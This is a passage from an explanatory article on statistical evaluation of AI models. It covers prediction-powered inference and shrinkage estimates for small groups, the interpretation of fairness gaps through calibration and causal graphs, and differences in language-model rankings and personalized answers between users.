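where Ȳ is the average human grade, and the F terms are the judge's averages over all the conversations and over those that people graded. The example has λ = 1. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate is 70%.

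With λ = 1, an inaccurate judge can make the estimate worse than one from human grades alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the judge's grades is more than twice their covariance with the human grades. If the two sets of grades have equal variance, the judge helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data, so that a useless judge gets a λ near zero.

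With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − ρ²)(1 − n/N) S²/n

for n human grades out of N records, where S² is the variance of the human grades and ρ is their correlation with the judge's. When N is large, a correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the human grades, 0.6 saves 36% and 0.8 saves 64%. The random sample is essential, since the correction assumes that the judge errs in the same way on the records that people did not grade.

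This method uses no data from other groups, but two extensions do. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, learn from other groups how the judge's scores translate into human ones, then correct the result with the target group's own human grades. They prove that in large samples this helps only if the relation is curved, for instance if human grades barely change between judge scores of 7 and 10. If the relation is a straight line, choosing λ already provides the same benefit.

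In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis (2025) shrink each corrected estimate toward the average automatic prediction for that group. They choose the amount of shrinkage with an unbiased risk estimate, as SureMap does. On Amazon reviews, the method cut mean squared error by 65% with a standard language model as the predictor and by 86% with one tuned for the task.

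### Prediction-powered smoothing

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, September 2026) combines these ideas with methods that statistical agencies use to estimate quantities such as incomes in small districts. The paper treats the evaluation set as a finite population, a fixed list of records that each have a grade someone could find out. The target is the average grade in each group, or domain, on that list. The only source of chance is which records the evaluator grades, so a 95% interval should contain the true average in 95% of repeated draws.

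This avoids assumptions about where the records came from, but the intervals then describe only the people and conversations already on the list. An evaluator who wants to know about new users still has to allow for differences between people.

The method, called PP-S, has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample in which every record has a known chance of selection, and grade it.
2. Compute a corrected estimate zᵢ for each domain with the λ formula, using one λ for all domains, and estimate its variance dᵢ.
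3. Fit a regression across domains that predicts the true average from known facts about each domain, such as the judge's average score there. Call the prediction rᵢ and the variance of the true averages around it σ².
4. Combine the two:

estimate = γᵢzᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)rᵢ, where γᵢ = σ²/(σ² + dᵢ)

This is ordinary shrinkage, except that each domain's estimate moves toward its own prediction instead of the overall mean. A second version, PP-TS, adds effects for broader categories, so the estimate for one type of maths problem borrows information mostly from other types of maths problem.

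Kawano and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets in which every grade was already known. They drew a sample of 10% of the grades and repeated this 100 times. One dataset has 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, so each sample contains about 27 graded answers per type. The target was the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model. In place of a judge, they used either an earlier model's answers or each question's historical difficulty, which is the share of about 2,200 earlier models that got it right. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

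| Method | Earlier maths model (correlation 0.31) | Earlier general model (0.33) | Historical difficulty (0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Corrected, λ chosen from data | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| PP-S | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| PP-TS | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With λ = 1, the two weak predictors made the estimates worse, which is consistent with the 0.5 rule. Shrinking the raw averages toward a common mean, without any predictor, lowered the error only from 8.2 to 8.0. Most of the improvement came from the predictors, especially from their averages for each task type. Coverage of the 95% intervals was 93% to 95% for all methods.

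Raw averages alone would need about 1,600 graded answers, instead of 932, to reach an error of 5.9 points. PP-TS with the weaker maths model as predictor reduces error only as much as about 240 extra answers would.

The other dataset, PRISM, contains 68,371 chatbot responses that 1,500 people rated from 1 to 100. Its 63 domains pair each of 21 language models with each of three types of conversation. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, predicted every rating for about six dollars. Its predictions correlated 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the domains' average ratings.

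| Method | Error with the judge alone | Error with judge and response details |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average (no judge) | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Corrected, λ chosen from data | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| PP-S | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| PP-TS | 1.94 | 1.72 |

The lowest error was 1.53 points, using 6,837 ratings. Raw averages would need nearly 16,000 ratings to match it. But this probably overstates the reduction for an ordinary chatbot, because one of the response details was whether the user had chosen that response over the alternatives, a choice most chatbots don't offer. Users rated chosen responses 28 points higher on average. With the judge alone, the lowest error was 1.94 points, which raw averages would need about 10,700 ratings to match, still a large reduction for six dollars.

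PP-S was better with the details and PP-TS without them, so evaluators need a way to choose. Kawano and colleagues use cross-validation with five folds, comparing each method's estimate with the raw average of the held-out fold. That raw average is itself noisy, so the comparison exaggerates the error. There is also a subtler bias. All five folds come from one sample, and if it happens to be too favourable, methods that follow the raw averages closely look better than they are. An earlier correction by Dong and Li removes the noise from the splitting. The new score also removes the bias from the sample:

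new score = Dong and Li's score − d + 2 Cov(raw average, method's estimate)

where d is the variance of the raw average.

| Way of choosing a method (PRISM) | Error of the chosen method | Reported error ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|
| New score | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Uncorrected cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Separate samples, half for checking | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Separate samples, a fifth for checking | 1.68 | 3.54 |

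The new score is no better than uncorrected cross-validation at picking a method. Its advantage is that its error estimate is close to the true error. An evaluator needs an accurate estimate to decide whether to pay for more grades.

These methods work only if the graded records are a random sample, but companies often send human graders the conversations that drew complaints. When Kawano and colleagues sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of chosen ones and ignored this in the analysis, the bias remained however many ratings they added, the intervals missed the true value far too often, and correcting with the judge did not help.

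### Comparing the reported gains

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated language models' accuracy on each topic by shrinking the topic's raw score toward a regression prediction. The table gives all results as typical error, so a 30% cut in squared error appears as a cut of about 16%.

| Method and test | Groups | Typical error compared with raw averages |
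|---|---|---|
| SureMap, income prediction | Race, sex and age | About 50% lower |
| SureMap, speech recognition | Sex and age | 50–71% lower |
| Fogliato and colleagues, language models | Topics and tasks | About 16% lower |
| Li and Ignatiadis, Amazon reviews | Sets of reviews | 41% or 63% lower |
| PP-TS, benchmark questions | Task types | 12–28% lower |
| PP-S, chatbot ratings | Models and conversation types | 39% lower |

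These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ in how much the groups vary and how many records each group has. Fogliato and colleagues found that the reduction in squared error was 19% with ten records per group and 14% with 50. Kawano and colleagues had at least 14 grades per domain, and their domains were not groups of people.

In each of the few direct comparisons, the researchers had developed one of the methods they compared. Khodak and colleagues found SureMap more accurate than structured regression on diabetes and income data, and similar or slightly better on speech. Fogliato and colleagues found that their method and structured regression performed about equally well when both used the same kind of regression. None of these papers compares SureMap with PP-S.

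### When a group really is different

Shrinkage can hide a model's poor performance on a group, just as it can for a single person. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% across groups, with a true standard deviation of 8 points, but is only 40% for one group. Simple shrinkage would typically give an estimate for that group of 69% with 10 records, 53% with 50 and 44% with 200.

Using shared attributes doesn't always help. In Microsoft's *Gender Shades* results, adding the separate effects of gender and skin tone predicts an error rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, far below the 20.8% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. Their sample had enough darker-skinned women for the data to outweigh the prediction. With only ten, structured regression or SureMap could have produced an estimate much closer to 8%, and the study might have missed its main finding.

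Both methods allow a cell to have an effect of its own, but they need data from that cell to detect it. Structured regression's test for combined effects is weak when cells are small. SureMap's risk estimate weights squared errors by the number of records in each group, so an error in a group of 210 counts 21 times as much as the same error in a group of ten. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates lean toward "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. They urge evaluators to examine confidence intervals as well.

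Fogliato and colleagues' 95% intervals guarantee coverage only on average across groups. If 19 groups' true scores always fall inside their intervals and one group's never does, average coverage is still 95%. Fogliato and colleagues advise against minimising average error when only some of the groups are of interest. The new cross-validation score has a similar limit because Kawano and colleagues average it over domains. In the chatbot test, they weighted domains by their share of traffic.

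Li and Ignatiadis report that their estimate was closer to the truth than the raw average for 71% of groups with the standard predictor and 81% with the tuned one. Average error fell by a large amount, but the estimate did not improve on the raw average for every group each time. Some of the losses were due to chance.

Methods that correct the judge with a group's own human grades are safer here. The simple prediction-powered estimate is right on average for every group, however unusual. The method of Emmenegger and colleagues is too, because the other groups affect only its precision. They also warn against averaging the corrections across groups. If a judge is 10 points too generous to most users but 10 points too harsh on speakers of one dialect, a shared correction would double the error for that dialect. Methods that avoid this bias give wider intervals, and with ten grades even those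 intervals are only approximate.

For a decision about one group, evaluators should therefore start from an estimate that uses human grades from that group only, with or without a judge's scores, and use the smoothed figure as a secondary check. They can also grade more of the group's records. Kawano and colleagues graded the same share of records in every domain, but their formulas allow different shares as long as each record's chance of selection is known. A company could grade all 40 conversations from a rare group and 5% of those from a common one.

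## What a gap between groups shows about fairness

A gap between groups' scores is not always evidence that a model is unfair, nor are equal scores always evidence that it is fair, though people often interpret them this way. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that both inferences can fail even with unlimited data and the best possible model.

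### Equal calibration, unequal accuracy

A risk model is calibrated if about 40 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 40% turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other prediction. Suppose a hospital's model puts patients into three risk bands and classifies a patient as ill if the risk is above 50%. It is perfectly calibrated for both the 1,000 younger patients and the 1,000 older ones.

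| Predicted risk | Model's answer | Chance the answer is right | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Healthy | 90% | 800 | 200 |
| 40% | Healthy | 60% | 100 | 500 |
| 80% | Ill | 80% | 100 | 300 |

The model is right for 720 + 60 + 80 = 860 of the younger patients (86%) but only 180 + 300 + 240 = 720 of the older ones (72%). Within each band, the answer is equally reliable at any age. Accuracy is lower for older patients because half of them are in the band where the answer is least certain. If the hospital knows nothing beyond the bands, no other rule could be more accurate for either group, since this one always gives the more likely answer.

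Other measures give different impressions of the same model:

| Measure | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 72% |
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients found) | 40% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate (share of healthy patients called ill) | 2.5% | 11% |
| Share of "ill" answers that are right | 80% | 80% |

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that an accurate model should be expected to have different error rates in two groups when their risks are distributed differently. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects tests for discrimination by people. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may have held minority borrowers to a stricter standard, or the two groups may have different distributions of risk. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu,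 Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) found that such comparisons gave misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

The hospital could make accuracy equal by also calling 175 of the low-risk younger patients ill. It would find about 18 more ill people but wrongly alarm about 157 healthy ones. Accuracy would then be 72% in both groups, but only because it fell for younger patients, which is known as levelling down.

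Real gaps are rarely so easy to explain. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that across age bands, the share of positive cases rises from 27% to 60% while AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.87. A different mix of patients could explain the lower AUROC, but as the paper acknowledges, the association doesn't prove this.

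### Causal graphs

To interpret a gap, evaluators need some idea of how the data arose. Pfohl and colleagues express such ideas as causal graphs, which are diagrams with a dot for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A missing arrow means that one quantity is assumed to have no direct effect on another. The simplest graphs have three dots, for a person's group, the features the model uses and the outcome it predicts.

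Suppose group membership affects the outcome only through people's features. The groups then have different mixes of features, but two people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. The best predictor is calibrated for both groups and doesn't need group membership as an input, but its accuracy, sensitivity and false-alarm rate can still differ between them. In a simulation of this case by Pfohl and colleagues, the settings imply that 28% of one group and 50% of the other have the outcome, and that even the best possible model would be about 72% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second.

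If there is also an arrow directly from group to outcome, the same features imply different risks in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example that women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal records to commit another violent crime, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate tools for women and men. In a simulation of this kind, people with one particular feature value have a risk of 29% in one group and 88% in the other. A model without group labels would predict about 58% for all of them, which is about 30 percentage points too high for the first group and 30 too low for the second. Adding the labels restores calibration, but accuracy and sensitivity may still differ between groups.

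In some problems the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose the symptoms are the same in both groups, but the disease is more common in one. Under the settings of another simulation, with a 50% cut-off, the best possible models would have these results:

| Model and measure | Group with 50% ill | Group with 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Without group labels: sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
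| Without group labels: accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| With group labels: sensitivity | 84% | 46% |
| With group labels: accuracy | 84% | 93% |

Without labels, the model has equal sensitivity and false-alarm rates in the two groups but is miscalibrated in both. A patient whose symptoms point neither way gets a predicted risk of 30%, though the true risk is 50% in one group and 10% in the other. Adding labels corrects this and makes the model more accurate for both groups, but it opens a 38-point gap in sensitivity. Judging by sensitivity alone would make the better-calibrated model seem unfair, though an ill person in the second group could still reasonably object to it, because their chance of a correct diagnosis has fallen from 72% to 46%. The hospital could find more of these cases by lowering the cut-off, but this would also cause more false alarms.

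| How the groups differ | Equal under the best model without group labels | Equal under the best model with them |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of features | True risk at each predicted risk | True risk at each predicted risk |
| Risk for the same features | Nothing guaranteed | True risk at each predicted risk |
| How common the outcome is, with the same symptoms | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate | True risk at each predicted risk |

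Equal accuracy is not guaranteed in any of these cases.

### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding controlled comparisons to the ordinary group scores. The evaluator chooses a control variable V, such as the model's input features, and tests whether predictions and outcomes are jointly independent of group among people with the same V. If they are, differences in V between the groups explain the gap in scores.

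One way to test this is to reweight the whole population so that it has the same mix of V as group a:

Tₐ = score of group a − score of the population with each record weighted by P(a | V)

In the hospital example, V is the risk band. Each band's weight is the share of its patients who are older: 20% in the 10% band, 83% in the 40% band and 75% in the 80% band. The model's accuracy over all 2,000 patients is 79%, but the weighted accuracy is 72%, which equals its accuracy for older patients. T is therefore zero, and the whole gap comes from the mix of risks.

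The right V to control for depends on the causal graph. Controlling for features works when the groups differ only in their mix of features. Controlling for the outcome works when they differ only in how common the outcome is, provided the model doesn't use group labels. Controlling for the model's own predictions works if those predictions are the best possible for each group. With the wrong V, a perfect model can appear to have an unexplained gap.

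A bad model can also pass the test. If the hospital's model called everyone healthy, it would miss every ill patient. It would still be right for 80% of younger patients and 54% of older ones, and T would again be zero after matching on risk band. The test also becomes less informative when the features almost determine a person's group, because nearly everyone with weight in the comparison then belongs to group a, and the evaluator is mostly comparing that group with itself.

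The team first tried the method on simulated data, training models on 50,000 people in each setting and testing them on 20,000 others. The results largely agreed with the theory. The team then used Californian census data from 2013 to 2018 for two tasks in which the true causal graph is unknown.

| | Earning over $50,000 | Having public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 950,000 | About 729,000 |
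| Lowest and highest share among ethnic groups | 20% (Hispanic), 50% (white) | 29% (Asian), 51% (Black) |
| Effect of giving the model race and ethnicity | Small improvements | Better predictions for nearly all groups |
| Do features explain the gaps? | To a greater degree | Generally not |

The insurance results suggest that, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of being insured differs by ethnic group. A model without group labels would then be miscalibrated for some groups, though the team found the errors were small in both tasks. In the income data, adding race and ethnicity to the shared model did not remove the miscalibration for a merged group of 8,910 people, but training a separate model for them did. The shared model may have fitted these people poorly because their group was so small.

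Controlled comparisons can also reveal a problem that raw scores do not show. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) examined how well the APACHE IV severity score predicted deaths in intensive care. The score was more accurate for African American patients than for white patients, but only because the two groups had different death rates. At equal death rates, it was consistently less accurate for African American patients. It ranked their risks better, with a higher AUROC, but it was badly miscalibrated for them. The public data included too few deaths among African American patients to generalise from these results, so they are best read as an illustration.

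### Who enters the data

All of these comparisons assume that the people in the dataset represent those on whom the model will be used, which is often untrue. For example, a bank finds out whether applicants repay a loan only if it accepts them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a lending policy trained to look fair on accepted applicants can learn to hide the disparity among all applicants.

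A causal graph can include this as a further dot for selection, with arrows from whatever affects a person's chance of entering the data. The consequences depend on where those arrows come from:

- If selection depends only on features or group, the best model with group labels stays calibrated in the full population. Its accuracy can still change because the mix of people changes.
- If it depends only on the outcome, predicted risks become wrong, but by the same amount in each group. In one simulation, 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it entered the data. A predicted risk of 50% then means a true risk of 33% in both groups.
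- If it depends on both outcome and group, the errors differ between groups.

The last case is the most troublesome. In another simulation, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of people with it in the first group and 25% in the second. If the model is perfectly calibrated on these data, then among people with a predicted risk of 20%, there are four recorded people without the outcome for every one with it. Those four represent five people in the full population, while the one with the outcome represents two in the first group and four in the second. The true risks are therefore 2 in 7 (29%) in the first group and 4 in 9 (44%) in the second.

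No test on the recorded data alone can detect this. Group scores and controlled comparisons both use the same incomplete records, and in those records a predicted risk of 20% is right for both groups. To correct the estimates, evaluators need outside information, such as a survey of people who never came to the clinic, or an explicit assumption about who is missing. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) found that changing how much weight each person receives can change the reported disparity, even when nobody is missing and the records and predictions stay the same.

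### Equal scores from an unfair system

A lender can also easily discriminate while using a calibrated score. In redlining, an illegal practice in US banking, lenders refuse loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and deliberately ignores income and credit history. If minority and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated for both groups. But the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods.

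The recorded outcome may itself be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, so it underestimated their needs. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the algorithm using synthetic data released from that study, converting its score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient had. The average prediction (1.35) was close to the true average (1.36), but the model underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for white patients.

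They found two sources for this gap. First, the score was too low by an average of 0.78 conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, a category that included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. Second, within this category, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more. Better predictions for the sickest patients would reduce the first problem, but not necessarily the second. Of two new models, one trained on costs and the other on illness, the second had an overall gap of only 0.13. Modenesi and colleagues point out that nobody could have found the problem by checking against costs alone, without a better measure of health.

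### Why the raw gap still matters

The mix of risks explains the gap, but that doesn't help an older patient whom the hospital's model misdiagnoses. The hospital also needs the 72% figure, whatever its cause, to decide how far to rely on the model for older patients. If doctors order a further test for everyone whose result is uncertain, they will need more tests for older patients.

Controlling for a variable can hide a harm if that variable is part of the problem. For example, face recognition at an office door may make errors on dark skin in dim light. Comparing only photos of equal quality could hide those errors, but the employees whom the camera rejects would still be locked out, because the lighting is part of the system they have to use.

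Even the "best possible model" is best only for the features its developer chose. Suppose the hospital adds a blood test that splits each group's 40% band into two halves, one with a risk of 5% and the other with a risk of 75%. Accuracy in that band rises from 60% to 85%. Overall accuracy rises to 88.5% for younger patients and 84.5% for older ones, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to 4. The controlled comparison was right that the mix of risks explained the old gap, but the hospital could still remove most of that gap by adding the test.

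An innocent explanation for a gap between groups can be possible without being likely. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on medical models, notes that a model can in principle learn to predict equally well for a group with little data, but that in practice training tends to favour the majority. Developers should therefore try collecting more data or changing the training method before they conclude that a group is inherently harder to predict.

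Public opinion doesn't settle whether such gaps are fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer detectors. Participants preferred equal accuracy when separate models for two races were equally accurate, or when they had no information about separate models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a detector that kept the difference as fairer. In one question, they tended to favor 88% accuracy for one race and 78% for the other over 88% for both, even though the gap would hurt one race and help nobody. They may have doubted that 88% for both was achievable, but their ratings are only weak evidence that such gaps are acceptable.

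### Two questions about one person

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is how well the model works for a group, which the raw score measures. The second is whether the model is at fault, meaning that a better model could serve the group better with the information available. Answering the second question requires a comparison.

Both questions also apply to a single subject. Model A in the ten-user example is 40% accurate for two users, so it doesn't work for them. Model B is 80% accurate for the same two users, which shows that a better model is possible and that the problem lies in A. If every model and every human expert scored about 40%, the records might contain too little information. The service would still be inadequate, but its developers should collect better data instead of retraining the model.

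With enough records, evaluators can adapt the weighted comparison to one person. Suppose one speaker gives a speech recogniser 60 voice commands, 40 in a noisy car and 20 in quiet places, and it transcribes 36 of them (60%) correctly. For other speakers, it is right 70% of the time in cars and 95% of the time in quiet places. Their average is 90% because only a fifth of their commands come from cars. If they had this speaker's mix of recordings, their average would be (40 × 70 + 20 × 95) / 60, or 78%.

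Background noise therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 30-point shortfall. The other 18 are unlikely to be due to chance, because sampling noise in the speaker's score has a standard deviation of only about 6 points. The model may be at fault, if the speaker's accent was rare in the training data, or the speaker's microphone may muffle speech. Testing the same speaker with another microphone could help to distinguish the two. But if the speaker drives for a living, the 12 points due to background noise matter as much as the rest, and the speaker should use the 60% figure to decide whether to rely on the recogniser.

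## Differences between users of language models

A language model's average score can hide three kinds of difference between users. People may prefer different answers to the same question, such as a single sentence or every step. They may also ask different kinds of questions, and a model may handle some better than others, for example by writing good code but dull stories. Finally, the model may give two people answers of different quality to the same question because of who they seem to be. Someone with unusual tastes or questions may only need to switch models, but the developer has to fix a model that answers some people worse than others.

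### Personal rankings of 20 models

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 people. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a query, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site combines everyone's votes into one ranking. A public dataset of votes from 2023 covers 13,383 users, of whom 115 voted at least 25 times. These 115 entered 59 different queries on average, and the most active entered 380.

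The team calculated each personal ranking in two ways. The first, Elo, comes from chess. Every model starts with a rating of 1,000. Before each vote, the formula predicts the chance that model a beats model b from their ratings, R:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

After the vote, a's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and b's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. The winner gains more if its opponent had a much higher rating.

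The Bradley-Terry method gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that a beats b with probability

β_a / (β_a + β_b)

The method uses all of a user's votes at once to find the model strengths that make those votes most probable. If one model won three of its four matchups with another, the best fit makes it three times as strong.

Gârbacea and colleagues then compared each personal ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Each comparison included only the models that user had judged.

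| Correlation with the overall ranking | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.32, 0.90 | −0.55, 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |
| Users with a significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

They conclude that many users have "fundamentally different model preferences" and that a single leaderboard misleads most people who use it to choose a model. They suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences than Elo, which averages them out.

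### Could the users agree after all?

The personal rankings rest on very few votes, so they may not be accurate enough to support the conclusion. Each vote compares two models, so in 59 votes each of the 20 models appears about six times. Those votes also cover less than a third of the 190 possible pairs.

Suppose that all users agree completely, and that the models' true win rates are spread evenly from 25% to 75%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If each model appears six times for a given user, the sampling noise in its win rate is about 20 points. The correlation between that user's ranking and the true one would then be about 15 / √(15² + 20²), or 0.6.

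| Votes by the user | Appearances per model | Expected correlation if everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.61 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.89 |

A few heavy voters raise the mean to 59 votes, so most of the 115 users probably cast fewer. If users agreed completely, the average correlation might therefore be a little over 0.5, not far above the observed Elo figure of 0.43. This estimate depends on the assumed win rates. If they ranged from 15% to 85%, a user with 59 votes would have an expected correlation of 0.75, and real disagreement could explain more of the gap. The data could help to settle this, because correlations should rise with the number of votes if noise is the main cause.

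The Bradley-Terry figure is harder to explain, but it is not good evidence of disagreement either. Both methods model the chance of a win in the same way, since setting β = 10^(R/400) turns the second formula into the first. With plenty of votes, they would put a user's models in nearly the same order, so someone who disagreed with the crowd would have a low correlation by both methods. Both columns of the table use the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from how the methods estimate strength, not from what users like.

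Bradley-Terry is unreliable when votes are few. If a model wins all its comparisons, no finite strength fits best, because a higher one always makes those wins more probable. Ignoring ties, a model with a true win rate of 75% has an 18% chance of winning six out of six. Elo avoids this problem because ratings start at 1,000 and move by less than 32 points per vote, which works like shrinkage. Even so, a model that always wins should rank high by either method, so sparse votes alone may not explain a correlation near zero. Software that mishandles missing pairs could be another cause. Comparing each user's Elo and Bradley-Terry rankings would help identify the cause.

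The paper's significance tests don't show whether a user's ranking is reliable. With 20 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be significant, so a user's ranking can agree with the crowd's without the correlation reaching significance. The 95% interval for the mean Elo correlation, 0.39 to 0.48, is as wide as resampling the 115 users would make it, so it shows how much the average might change with different users, but not how much a user's ranking might change with different votes. The appendix has charts of topics and writing styles and details of a prediction model, but no measure of how repeatable a user's ranking is.

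A split-half test would provide one:

1. Divide each user's votes at random into two halves and rank the models from each half.
2. Correlate the two rankings from the same person.
3. Correlate half-rankings from different people.
4. Compare the two averages.

In the example above, two halves of one person's 59 votes would have a correlation of only about 0.23, even though that person's preferences never change. This figure therefore needs to be compared with the correlation between halves from different people. If that were also 0.23, there would be no sign of personal taste. If it were 0.10, the ratio of the two correlations, 0.43, would estimate how similar people's true rankings are.

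Gârbacea and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict users' ratings of the models from the topics and style of their queries. The networks' error was lower than that of guessing the average for every user, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry ratings. If these gains are real, users differ in lasting ways. But the networks had 778 inputs and only 97 users to learn from. The team also chose each network's design by its error on the same 18 users who supplied the final result, which makes the error look too low.

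### What users ask

Even if a user ranks models the same way each time, the ranking may not reflect the user's taste, because users judge answers to their own questions. Suppose Model X wins 60% of comparisons on code and 45% on stories, while Model Y wins 50% and 55%. Someone who asks about code nine times in ten should expect a win rate of 58.5% from X and 50.5% from Y. Someone who asks for stories nine times in ten should expect 46.5% from X and 54.5% from Y. These two people should choose different models, even if they would always agree on which answer is better.

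In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes on 53 models, which Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, collected between April and July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories, and compared the model ranking in each broader category with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, 0.76 for simple queries, 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

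These categories have far more votes than any one user, so the differences are much easier to believe. The largest was for minimax-m1, a model that ranked 19th overall but first on mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses. Its z-score, the difference in win rates divided by its standard error, was above 8. If only chance were at work, the largest z-score among all 2,809 comparisons (53 models in 53 categories) would usually be below 4.

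The overall ranking also depends on who uses the site. About 30% of prompts concern programming and AI. More than 1,000 are plain greetings, and users still picked a winner for 79% of those. Users asked how many r's are in "strawberry" 205 times. A novelist who follows the overall ranking is therefore relying heavily on votes from programmers and people testing chatbots.

People in different neighbourhoods of the same city could also get answers of different quality about their own area, even if the model knew nothing else about them. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) reports that the accuracy and coverage of information about local venues vary with a neighbourhood's education, income and population density. GPT-6 Luna had a lower rate of invented information than the older GPT-4o-mini (24.3% against 35.2%), but giving it access to web search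 did not consistently help.

### The same question from different accounts

Developers usually test a language model without any memory of earlier conversations, but many people use it through an account that stores facts about them or draws on their search history. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. The researchers also gave the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no account or history.

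For all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, answers varied more between accounts than between stateless runs. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from stateless runs but only 35% of answers from accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. This variation isn't necessarily a fault, since people with different interests may want different suggestions.

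The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two on medicine and two on ethics. For one medical question, the accounts produced all four answer choices, including some that never appeared in stateless runs. This finding is more worrying than differences in taste because a medical answer can be wrong. But Wang and colleagues chose questions to which stateless answers already varied, so the results don't show how often accounts change an answer in general. The results also can't separate lasting differences between users from chance or from other features of the app. Asking each person to repeat the question in a new chat would help, for the same reason that repeat sessions help in studies of brain signals.

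To test more questions, the team simulated ten users by giving each model either someone's earlier conversations or a short personal profile, then asked 514 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores varied more between simulated users than between stateless runs, and Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any stateless run. The range was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, so Wang and colleagues argue that personalization could completely reorder the ranking. The order would change only if personalization affected some models more than others.

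They also found that for 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave users with simulated histories at least one answer that it had not given in ten stateless runs. Part of that 23% is due to chance, because ten more stateless runs would also have produced some new answers. Doing those extra runs would show how large that part is.

### How well a model can infer a person's interests

Personalization can help only if the system's inferences about its user are correct. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests this for recommendation systems by giving a language model a record of what someone watched, liked or skipped and asking it to name that person's interests, with supporting evidence. To count as supported, an interest usually needs at least two deliberate signals, such as likes, or three weaker ones, such as long viewing times, without too many skips or dislikes. The model's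 score is F1, which combines precision, the share of claimed interests that have enough evidence, and recall, the share of discoverable interests that the model finds.

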